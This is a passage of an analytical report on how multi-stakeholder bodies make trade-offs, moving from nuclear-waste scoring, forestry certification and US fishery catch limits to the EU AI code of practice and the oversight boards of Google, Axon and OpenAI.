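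The members used swing weighting, in which they asked how large the difference was between the top and bottom of each scale and how much that difference mattered. This deals with the unequal ranges in the release example. Security and public safety over the first 300 years each got 23.3% of the weight. The burden on future generations and flexibility, meaning the freedom to change course later, each got 16%. Worker safety got 7.7%, the environment 7.1% and ease of implementation 4%. Local amenity and socio-economic effects shared the remaining 2.6%, because they depended mostly on the site, which nobody had chosen yet.

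For the most dangerous waste, every form of deep burial scored higher than every form of storage. Phased burial, in which the repository stays open for up to 300 years before closure, scored highest. Burial with early closure scored nearly as high.

This result was much less fragile than the one in the release example. Burial still won when the committee halved the weight on future burdens, and when it used the highest cost estimates for burial with the lowest for storage. Storage would have won only if flexibility had carried about 35% of the weight, more than twice what it had. In the hardest test, the committee used weights and scores that reflected the views of environmental groups. Burial with early closure still ranked just ahead of local underground stores, but phased burial ranked below some of the storage options. For uranium, small changes in the weights would have favoured storage.

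Varying the weights doesn't test the assumptions behind the scores or account for what they leave out, though. Burial scored well partly because the specialists assumed it would relieve future generations of a burden, which is true only if the repository doesn't leak. At least one committee member disputed this. The weighted score also left out public safety after 300 years, because nobody could assume that stores would last longer. Much of the argument over burial is about what happens after that, so the committee had to assess long-term safety separately. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, thought the scores were generally reasonable but had misgivings about whether the summary gave enough information for an informed judgement.

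The committee used the totals as an aid to thinking. It compared them with a looser discussion of each option as a whole, then debated its recommendations clause by clause until all the members could support them. One member supported them but recorded a fundamental concern that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of burial. The committee recommended deep burial, with secure storage in the meantime, and said that communities should volunteer to host the repository and be able to withdraw up to an agreed point. The members unanimously preferred closing the repository early, but left open whether to recommend it because they couldn't agree.

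The public's preferences were also hard to combine into one result. In three public exercises, 58% to 61% of participants chose storage or phased burial, both of which would let people retrieve the waste. But 60% to 97% of participants in the same exercises chose some form of burial. People who chose phased burial were counted in both majorities. Most of the committee read the results as support for burial, and a later consultation seemed to confirm this, but someone who preferred storage could have cited the figures for retrievable options just as accurately.

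Environmental groups mostly opposed the main recommendation. Greenpeace (2006) objected that the order of the draft recommendations made burial look like the first priority, when the urgent task was to package and store existing waste properly. Still, *Nuclear risk management on stage*, a paper by analysts who worked on the scoring, describes the recommendations as remarkably well received overall. The government accepted deep burial and a staged process that October, according to IEMA (2006), and CoRWM reaffirmed its support for burial in 2018.

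Twenty years after the report, Britain still has no site for a repository. *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) reports that only parts of west Cumbria are still under consideration, after Lincolnshire County Council withdrew. The repository might open in the 2050s and could cost between £20 billion and £53 billion in 2017–18 prices. The process also requires a test of public support before the government can choose a site. *Special investigation* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that officials have abandoned three areas after local opposition, leaving two. In July 2026, environmental groups left the partnership that discusses the project in South Copeland, one of the two remaining areas (Cavanagh, 2026, *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks*).

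The committee's method worked for deciding what to do with the waste, but a different rule applies to deciding where to put it. A community can withdraw, which gives it a veto, and the waste stays in its present stores unless a community agrees to take it. Forcing a site on a community had already failed in Britain, so the veto may well be the better choice, but it is slow. An AI body could face the same problem if it agreed on a general policy and then needed the consent of each town that would host a data centre.

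### Three chambers for the world's forests

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is a non-profit that sets standards for responsible forestry and runs a certification scheme for forests and their products. It has more than 1,000 members, including timber companies, environmental groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. FSC's *Governance* explains that the General Assembly, which normally meets every three years, has economic, social and environmental chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer countries (the "North") and poorer countries (the "South"). Within each half, organisations have 90% of the votes and individuals have 10%.

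This system makes it harder to win by recruiting allies. If 500 more timber companies joined, the economic chamber would still have a third of the votes, and each company's share would shrink. FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) also limit how many absent members one member can vote on behalf of.

Under FSC's *Statutes*, as amended in 2014, members try to reach consensus first. If they have to vote, a motion needs a simple majority in each chamber and two thirds of all the votes. A motion can meet either requirement and still fail the other. If every social and environmental member and 49% of the economic chamber support a motion, it has 83% of the total vote but fails because it lacks a majority in the economic chamber. A motion with 60% in each chamber fails because it has less than two thirds of the total.

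The board works in a similar way. Each chamber has four of the twelve seats, and a decision that isn't unanimous needs at least seven votes, including two from each chamber.

This veto is weaker than the one in the release example. A chamber has many members who can disagree with each other, so opponents of a motion have to persuade half of a chamber rather than rely on one delegate. But a well-organised minority can still block a motion. The northern members of the economic chamber could do so with only a sixth of the total vote if they all voted against it.

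*Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, by the campaign group Earthsight, reports complaints that the timber industry organises to veto the most important rule changes. Its main example is less convincing. At the 2022 assembly in Bali, the FSC reversed its policy on companies that had converted forests to plantations. Under the voting rule in the statutes, that reversal would have needed majorities in the environmental and social chambers too, so an industry veto can't be the whole explanation.

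The rule favours existing standards, since they stay in force when a motion fails. This may be tolerable in forestry, which changes slowly. The same bias would be more dangerous for AI, where a standard that was strict for one generation of models could be weak for the next, and any chamber that benefited from the old standard could block its replacement. One solution would be to give standards an expiry date, so that a chamber could not keep an old standard just by blocking a new one.

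The system also depends on who gets a chamber. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists motions from its 2025 assembly, including one to create a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples and another to change the balance between individuals and organisations. A fourth chamber would give Indigenous members a veto of their own instead of a share of other groups' votes. If the voting rule stayed the same, it would also make every future change harder to pass.

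### Turning many views back into one number

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a system for governing language models that combines a weighted score with stakeholder power. Seven groups would take part: democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. Their views would feed into an Incident Severity Score, a rating from 0 to 1 of how seriously a use of AI threatens democracy. The score covers dangers such as surveillance and election manipulation but not a model's benefits, so it could inform only part of a release decision.

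The simplest version of the score uses four factors, each from 0 to 1: the size of the harm, how easily someone could exploit the system, how easily the harm could be repeated, and how many people it would reach. Sahoo and Chhawacharia offer two ways to combine the factors, which they call I, E, R and X:

- The linear score is the weighted average, w_I × I + w_E × E + w_R × R + w_X × X.
- The multiplicative score is 1 − (1 − I)^w_I × (1 − E)^w_E × (1 − R)^w_R × (1 − X)^w_X.

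The choice of formula can change the decision. Suppose the factors are 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 and the weights are equal. The linear score is 0.55, but the multiplicative score is about 0.64. Under the proposal, a committee could require changes to a system scoring above 0.6 and temporarily suspend one scoring above 0.8. It could therefore require changes to this system under the multiplicative formula but not under the linear one. The multiplicative formula also lets a single factor act as a hard limit, because the total is 1 whenever any factor with a positive weight reaches 1.

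The full version covers seven categories of risk and allows for risks that make each other worse. It would be trained on past incidents that people had rated for severity. Each stakeholder group gets a rating, u, which depends on its expertise, how much the risks affect it and how well its views fit the trained model. Group k's share of influence is exp(u_k) divided by the sum of exp(u) for all seven groups.

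The designers' settings largely determine who has influence under this formula. Suppose expertise and impact both run from 0 to 1. Technical experts score 1 for expertise and 0 for impact, an affected community scores the reverse, and both groups fit the model equally well. The proposal allows a multiplier of up to 1.5 for expertise and up to 2 for impact. At those maximums, the community gets about 65% more influence than the experts. If the designers lower the impact multiplier to 1, which is also permitted, the experts get about 65% more influence than the community.

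The mathematics also has gaps. Sahoo and Chhawacharia use the same symbol for the weights of the seven groups and the weights of the seven risk categories, and they don't give the step that connects them, so it isn't clear how a group's influence changes the score. They also write that the thresholds for intervention will fall as the system matures, but only the highest does, from 0.8 to 0.75. The other two rise, from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.5 to 0.6. These problems are fixable, but a government couldn't use the formula as it stands.

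Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that turning many groups' views into one number is a political act, but argue that visible weights are better than the hidden ones in supposedly neutral assessments. They add that high scores should start a discussion, not produce an automatic decision. CoRWM's experience supports their argument to some extent, since anyone could see its weights and test what happened when they changed. But CoRWM had no pass mark. Once a score of 0.6 or 0.8 gives a committee new powers over a company, both the company and its critics have a strong reason to dispute even small differences in the score.

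When the groups' weights differ too much, the proposal requires them to explain their reasons and check whether different weights would change the result. If they still can't agree, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities prevails. This rule gives some protection to people who might otherwise lose every vote, but it also gives an affected community a reason to exaggerate, because it can get its way if the disagreement is large enough. Industry has a reason to keep its stated views close enough to everyone else's to avoid triggering the procedure.

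Sahoo and Chhawacharia also promise stakeholders "veto rights" in high-risk cases. But in the detailed version, affected communities can demand an independent review, after which the committee must reconsider and the company must show that it has reduced the risk. This right is useful, but it isn't a veto, because the committee can still let the company go ahead.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their weighting method assumes rational behaviour and may overlook strategic manipulation. They plan to test the score on past cases, including Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data in elections, under several sets of stakeholder weights. If the score supported intervention under almost any reasonable weights, the groups could leave much of their disagreement unresolved. They would still have to settle that disagreement by argument or vote if the result depended on the weights.

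## How balancing can become a way to avoid a hard choice

Groups that disagree about how much weight to give each goal can agree not to decide. A body can hold regular meetings, commission studies and publish statements that every member supports, while the developer carries on as before. Such a body may be worse than none, because the public would wrongly believe that someone was weighing innovation against safety.

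### Five ways to leave a choice unmade

The simplest way to avoid a hard choice is to list goals without ranking them. The UK government has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel with members from the public sector, industry, universities and civil society. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, the panel's chair, Tennison (2026), writes that responsibility includes effectiveness, equity, security, resilience, environmental sustainability, democratic legitimacy and value for money, "in no particular order". An advisory panel can reasonably work from such a list, and Tennison says the panel is not a governance body. But the list wouldn't help a department choose between a cheap chatbot and a more accurate one. If a body with power over releases adopted a similar list, it would face Jensen's objection that people with several unranked goals can justify almost anything.

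Members can also agree on wording that each side interprets differently. Suppose a charter requires "reasonable steps to limit risk before release". A safety campaigner may take this to mean testing until the risk is low, while an investor may take it to mean whatever testing fits the schedule. Both can vote for it, but they will disagree again the first time a model needs more testing than the schedule allows. The developer's interpretation will probably prevail because its staff apply the wording every day.

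Postponement is harder to judge, since waiting is often right. If a two-week test could reveal a serious fault, the body should usually wait. A delay looks more like avoidance when it has no end date and nobody has said what evidence would settle the question. Like a veto, a delay also leaves the default in place, so a body that studies a model while leaving it on sale has in effect allowed the sale.

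Delegates can also avoid a hard choice by trading favours, which political scientists call logrolling. For example, a body might have three delegates, who represent investors, a city that hosts a data centre, and the wider public. The investors propose skipping a round of tests, which would benefit them by 4 but harm the city by 1 and the public by 4. The city proposes opening the data centre early by burning gas on site, which would benefit the city by 4 but harm the investors by 1 and the public by 4. Each proposal alone would lose by two votes to one. If the investors and the city agree to support each other, both proposals pass. The investors and the city each gain 3 and the public loses 8, a net loss of 2.

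Some trades do more good than harm. If the public lost only 2 from each proposal, the same deal would produce a net gain of 2, because each partner would get what it cared about most. But the public would still lose both times, and the minutes would show only two ordinary majority votes.

Finally, a body can spread responsibility among so many people that nobody answers for the result. Experts advise, a committee recommends, a board takes note and an executive acts. After an accident, each can truthfully point to the others. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people give away control of AI one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. It draws on sociological research which found that organisations often adopt a structure because it looks legitimate, even if it has little effect on their work. Three of the four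 authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The paper's fifty historical examples illustrate the argument but do not test it.

### How people judge someone who weighs a life against money

Members may have a psychological reason to keep their trade-offs vague. Many communities treat some values, such as life or justice, as sacred, meaning too important to exchange for ordinary goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) examines what happens when someone weighs a sacred value against money, which it calls a taboo trade-off.

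Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from American campus political groups for their first experiment. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers measured outrage by combining the students' anger, their opinion of anyone who would allow the purchase and their wish to punish that person. Outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones, though libertarians showed little at either kind.

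The second experiment is closer to the situation of a governing body. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In half the versions, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old called Johnny, or on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other half, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off because it sets one sacred value against another. The versions also differed in what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. The table gives the average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

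| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| A life against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One life against another | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants respected long thought when the choice was between two lives, but resented it when the choice was between a life and money. Even when Robert chose Johnny's life over the money, outrage was about 3.4 if he had thought for a long time, compared with 1.51 if he had decided quickly.

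A member of an AI body who said that a delay would cost $1 billion and prevent an estimated three deaths might get a similar reaction. The member would be safer saying that the body had balanced all the relevant factors. Reframing the choice could also help. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. The reframing can be honest, since a hospital might use $1 million to save other children. But a developer could also present a commercial decision as a choice between lives.

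These participants judged fictional people, and neither experiment observed a real committee. The results suggest that committee members have a motive to hide trade-offs, but they don't show how often members act on it.

### Fishery councils before and after a hard limit

A better test would compare the same mixed body with and without a hard limit. US fisheries come close to this. In 1976 Congress created eight regional councils to manage fishing in federal waters, which mostly lie 3 to 200 nautical miles offshore. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026), each council's voting members are state fishery officials, a regional director of the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), and people whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints from state governors' lists. The appointees include people from commercial and recreational fishing.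 The councils decide by majority vote, and the Secretary approves their plans.

Those plans must now meet ten national standards, including preventing overfishing, treating residents of different states fairly, keeping costs down, protecting fishing communities and promoting safety at sea. Overfishing means catching fish so fast that it threatens a stock's ability to supply its maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch it can provide in the long term. The standards can conflict, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *Ending Overfishing and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters*.

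The original law also told councils to aim for the "optimum yield", which it defined as the maximum sustainable yield "modified" by economic, social or ecological factors. A council could read this as permission to raise the catch to protect jobs. In 1996 Congress changed "modified" to "reduced". The change matched the view of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, that such adjustments should not increase the catch from a depleted stock. Congress also told councils to rebuild depleted stocks, normally within ten years.

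Overfishing continued anyway. *Prelude to Sustainability*, an account by NMFS staff Tromble, Lambert and Benaka, lists the need to satisfy several objectives among the causes, along with oversized fleets, poor data, accidental catches and foreign fishing. Lower catch limits reduce fishermen's income at once, while the benefits come later. The rules also allowed delay. A council had a year to write a rebuilding plan, which could let overfishing continue for several years if the stock would still recover by the deadline. In 1994 managers limited boats in the South Atlantic to one fish per trip for Warsaw grouper and speckled hind. Scientists planned to wait until 2012 to assess whether this had worked.

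In 2006 Congress took away much of this freedom. Each council now has to set annual catch limits no higher than its scientific committee recommends. Rebuilding plans have to end overfishing as soon as they take effect. The limits began in 2010 for stocks subject to overfishing and in 2011 for most others. The councils kept their mixed membership and still divided the catch among groups, but they could no longer settle a dispute by letting everyone catch more.

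The government's figures cover years before and after the change. The 2006 figures come from NOAA (2007), the agency that includes NMFS, and the 2007 figures come from NMFS's *2007 Status of U.S. Fisheries* (2008). The Congressional Research Service gives the figures for 2011, and NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* gives the latest.

| Year | Stocks subject to overfishing | Stocks with known status | Share |
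|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 48 | 242 | 20% |
| 2007 | 41 | 244 | 17% |
| 2011 | 36 | 258 | 14% |
| 2024 | 23 | 372 | 6% |

The number of stocks subject to overfishing has roughly halved since 2006, but catch limits don't explain the whole decline. According to Tromble and colleagues, the share of stocks subject to overfishing had already fallen from 26% in 2000 to 17% in 2007, or about 1.3 percentage points a year, twice the average rate since then. The share also fell partly because scientists worked out the status of 128 more stocks, most of which were in good condition. If the number of stocks with a known status had stayed at 244, the 23 subject to overfishing in 2024 would make up 9% rather than 6%.

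Other policies probably helped too. Programmes that give each fisherman a fixed share of the catch have reduced oversized fleets. *Examining the 10-Year Rebuilding Dilemma for U.S. Fish Stocks* argues that the ten-year deadline made preventing overfishing a priority, because a council that put off cuts might need drastic ones near the end.

A comparison between councils is more informative. The North Pacific council, which manages the waters off Alaska, never had a stock subject to overfishing from 1997 to 2007, while each of the other seven councils had at least one in 2007. The North Pacific council already kept catches within its scientists' recommendations, although no law required it to. Alaska's fisheries differ from the others in many ways, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that a mixed body can control overfishing if it accepts a firm limit. It also shows that such a body can sometimes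 impose the limit on itself.

Some people clearly lose out under the limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that the limits may harm small-scale fishermen most, and that people who give up income now may have left the industry by the time a stock recovers. The American Fisheries Society's *AFS Special Committee Report* describes a loss of trust in the system in some regions and sectors where people think the limits are too tight.

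Managers can still find ways around a hard limit. The councils appoint the scientists who advise them. In 2015, the government proposed guidelines that would have let managers average several years of data. Pew Charitable Trusts (2015), which campaigns for ocean conservation, objected that an average could hide a single year of overfishing. About 9% of stocks exceeded their catch limits in 2024. The environmental group NRDC's *By the Numbers* finds relatively little progress against overfishing over the past decade.

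Outsiders also need timely figures to tell whether managers are respecting a limit. NMFS normally sends its annual report to Congress in the spring, but it did not release the 2024 report on time, according to Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025). A year later, in early April 2026, the 2023 report was still the most recent.

An AI body would find it harder to copy this system. Fishery scientists can estimate a sustainable catch for many stocks and check the results against later surveys. Nobody can measure a frontier model's risk in an equivalent way, so a law that bound an AI body to its scientists' advice would give those scientists much more discretion than fishery scientists have. Fishery managers can also learn from their mistakes, because a depleted stock can often recover, and they have rebuilt 51 stocks since 2000. An AI body might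 not get a second chance after a catastrophe caused by AI.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Drafting of the code began in September 2024, with almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Thirteen independent experts, serving as chairs and vice-chairs, led four working groups. The chairs included computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Participants commented on the drafts, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote them and nobody else had a vote.

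The group published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first two listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, along with cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. The third moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights onto a list of additional risks that developers could consider. Rights groups objected that companies would tend to ignore anything optional.

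A legal argument supported the change. The act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker models can discriminate too. The final code, published in July 2025, tells developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. But it names only four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

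This ranking was a real choice, whether or not it was the right one, and anyone could compare the drafts to see which concerns had lost ground. The code is much less definite about how much risk is too much. It requires each developer to set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them before going ahead. Although almost 1,000 people took part in the process, the code leaves the most important trade-off, the level of acceptable risk, largely to the developer.

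The companies also had better access to the drafters. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that developers had attended special workshops with the chairs while civil society had fewer opportunities to be heard. The Commission had announced these workshops from the start because the code was addressed mainly to developers, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. Developers know best which tests are practical, but they also gain most from weak rules, so it would have been fairer to give their critics equal time with the chairs.

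The code remains voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The act lets the Commission enforce the underlying duties from August 2026, so officials can now challenge a developer whose own criteria are too lenient. How firmly they do so will largely determine whether the code settled how much risk is acceptable or only postponed that decision.

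### Agreeing on a limit for different reasons

Leaving some disagreements unresolved can be useful. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why, and he called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". One person may want to protect an endangered species because nature has value in itself, and another because the species might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without settling the philosophical question or giving up a deeply held belief.

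Sunstein distinguished this from agreement on an abstract principle, as when everyone supports equality but disagrees about what it requires. The distinction helps to separate useful vagueness from avoidance. Members who agree that a model must pass a particular test have made a decision, even if their reasons differ, but if they agree only that AI should be safe and fair, they haven't yet decided anything about the model. Sunstein saw some value in abstract agreements, since a country may need a constitution before its citizens agree on the details. But a constitution usually comes with courts that will eventually interpret it, while a charter for an AI developer may have no body to do this.

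Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research shows that a mixed committee can agree on a clear line. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. The 16 members included doctors, lawyers and a theologian, and they disagreed about the moral status of an embryo. Their 1984 report recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the beginning of the body's layout, appears around that time. After this stage an embryo can no longer split into twins, and it does not yet have a nervous system that could feel pain. A member could support the line for either reason, or because the law needed a line somewhere.

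Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos and published their dissent with the report. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it too.

The limit was easier to accept at first because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days. In 2016, two research teams, in Britain and the United States, kept embryos developing for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. Pressure to change it grew once it began to prevent experiments that scientists could do. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket ban on going past 14 days, and in late 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the British limit to 28 days. Supporters say that research on the third and fourth weeks could help explain miscarriages and heart defects. Opponents worry that a limit offers no real protection if it is moved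 as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Both sides have a point, but it is reassuring that scientists in Britain can't extend the limit by reinterpreting a word. Parliament would have to change the law, in public. An AI body could get a similar benefit by setting limits on dangerous capabilities before any model reaches them, while the limits have little effect on developers. It should expect the strongest pressure to relax them later, when a developer has a finished model that slightly exceeds one.

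### An open trade-off without consent

A trade-off can also be stated openly and still lack public consent. As Austin recounts, Sam Altman told Politico in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. He was explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this choice.

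Altman deserves some credit for candour, because almost every useful technology does some harm and an executive who denied it would make the trade-off harder to discuss. Tetlock's experiments also suggest that he would have attracted less anger by avoiding the subject. But he did not say which bad things people should accept, how many, or who would suffer them. A fraud victim and a victim of an engineered disease would probably want different answers. Without those details, his remark is closer to a general principle than a limit anyone could check.

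Austin says that most people would reject the trade, but the polls cited in support didn't include a question about it. A multi-stakeholder body could give some of the affected groups a part in the decision if it made a more specific decision than Altman did. If its members only agreed that AI brings both benefits and harms, they would make the developer's choice look more legitimate without changing it.

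### How to tell whether a body is deciding

Outsiders usually can't see what members think or say in private, but they can check whether the body published a ranking of its goals, or a limit, before it knew which model the rule would affect. A promise to balance every relevant factor would fail this test. So would a limit that applies only "where appropriate", unless the body says who decides when that is.

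They can also look for a record of who lost. Most hard choices leave someone worse off, so a decision with no recorded losers should be suspect. US fishery plans must include a statement of their economic and social effects on the people who fish. A similar statement for an AI release might record that small companies would wait three months longer for access, or that residents near a data centre would breathe more exhaust. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat universal support for an arrangement as a warning sign. That goes a little too far, since people do sometimes agree, but universal support is less impressive when nobody had to give anything up.

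Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named person with defined authority to be responsible for each important decision, so that others can later ask why it was made. This is hard to do in a body whose members decide together. One solution is to publish each member's vote and have the chair sign the reasons for the decision. Members would then find it harder to blame the committee, but they might also become too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate low by refusing the sickest ones. They propose that reviewers ask whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, instead of judging only the outcome.

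The most telling evidence is a case in which the body refused something a powerful member wanted. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns about it for years, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A new AI body that hasn't yet had to refuse anything can say so, and ask independent observers to watch it test whether the developer stops when told to.

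More refusals don't necessarily mean better oversight, because a developer that expects a refusal may fix the problem first. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore put more weight on how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A body could inflate that number too, by counting small changes of wording, so outsiders would need to know what the developer gave up for each change. Delaying a release by a month to allow more testing would be good evidence of oversight, while adding a paragraph to a press release would be almost none.

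## Boards, trusts and councils attached to one AI company

A body that never refuses its company anything may simply have no way to refuse. Whether it can depends mainly on five powers.

The broadest power such a body can have is to appoint and remove directors, because directors hire and fire the chief executive. Using this power is drastic, so a body with no other power will seldom use it. The power to block a particular decision, such as a release, is easier to use. Both powers require access to internal information, since a body can't block a test it hasn't heard about. A body that can publish without the company's permission can warn outsiders. This matters most when its advice isn't binding, because a company loses little by ignoring advice in private. The body also has to be hard to dissolve. If the company can close it, dismiss its members or stop its funding, the members have a reason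 not to use their other powers.

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett uses "ethics board" for any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, whether it has most of these powers or none.

### Google's council and Axon's board

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on ethical questions about AI, such as the use of facial recognition. The members included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One of the academics declined to serve. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it met.

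The council had none of the five powers, but it closed too early to show how a purely advisory body performs. More can be learned from how its members were chosen. Google picked all of them, apparently hoping for a range of political views, and the people who had to accept the result had no part in the choice. Employees had no seat either, although they influenced the council more than it influenced Google.

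Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine members, most of the board, resigned, and Axon paused the project.

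The Axon board could publish its views, and public embarrassment probably contributed to the pause. But members can resign in protest only once, and the resignations left Axon with fewer critics on its board. Axon took the board's advice on face recognition, where it was willing to listen, but not on the drones, where the chief executive had already made up his mind.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

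OpenAI's board formally had much more power. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion without getting a seat on that board, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave few details. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had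 not required his removal.

The board could legally dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and its main investor. Many employees also owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. The board's silence weakened its position further, because nobody outside could judge whether it had a good reason. A body that plans to use a drastic power needs evidence it can publish, and probably some support among the staff.

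OpenAI's new board started with three American men. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a specialist in AI governance, told VentureBeat that a technology meant for the whole world needed overseers from other groups, including people from outside the United States. OpenAI later added women and more men, but none joined as a delegate of any group.

### What the attorneys general required

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". After pressure from both states, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control.

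OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. That stake was worth about $130 billion by March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares give the foundation alone the right to appoint the company's directors. Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval for actions such as changing its mission, selling major assets or creating other shares that vote on directors. Only the foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to end the foundation's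 right to appoint directors.

The two states also set conditions for the Safety and Security Committee:

- It stays a committee of the foundation, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives everything that its directors regularly receive.

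This design is strong when judged by the five powers. The foundation appoints the directors, the committee can block a release, and the chair has access to information. The agreement with California can end only if both sides consent, and the state can take disputes to court. The design is weakest on publication, because the agreements don't require the committee to publish its decisions or reasons, although the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

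### A safety decision with nothing to balance

The most unusual condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security, and not the financial interests of stockholders or "any other interest". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important concession the states obtained.

The condition is nearly the opposite of a multi-stakeholder mandate. When deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, a director is not allowed to weigh investors' returns against the danger, or to consider the interests of staff or customers except as part of humanity.

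The mission is broad, though. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Suppose a model would speed up medical research but also help some criminals break into computers. Directors considering only the mission could vote for release to help patients or against it to protect the criminals' victims. A director could even argue that the company needs the revenue to pursue its mission. The condition therefore rules out an openly commercial reason for taking a risk, but still leaves directors to decide how to weigh innovation against safety.

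Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions. If the company treated a military contract or a cut in testing staff as an ordinary business matter, the directors could weigh profit as usual.

The Conversation reports that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 omits the word "safely", which was in the previous year's statement. This change probably didn't affect the directors' duty, because the California agreement refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and requires that mission to stay in place.

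### The committee's record by late 2026

When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. There is now a little evidence from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, in which Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for delays to models and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company hadn't resisted. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

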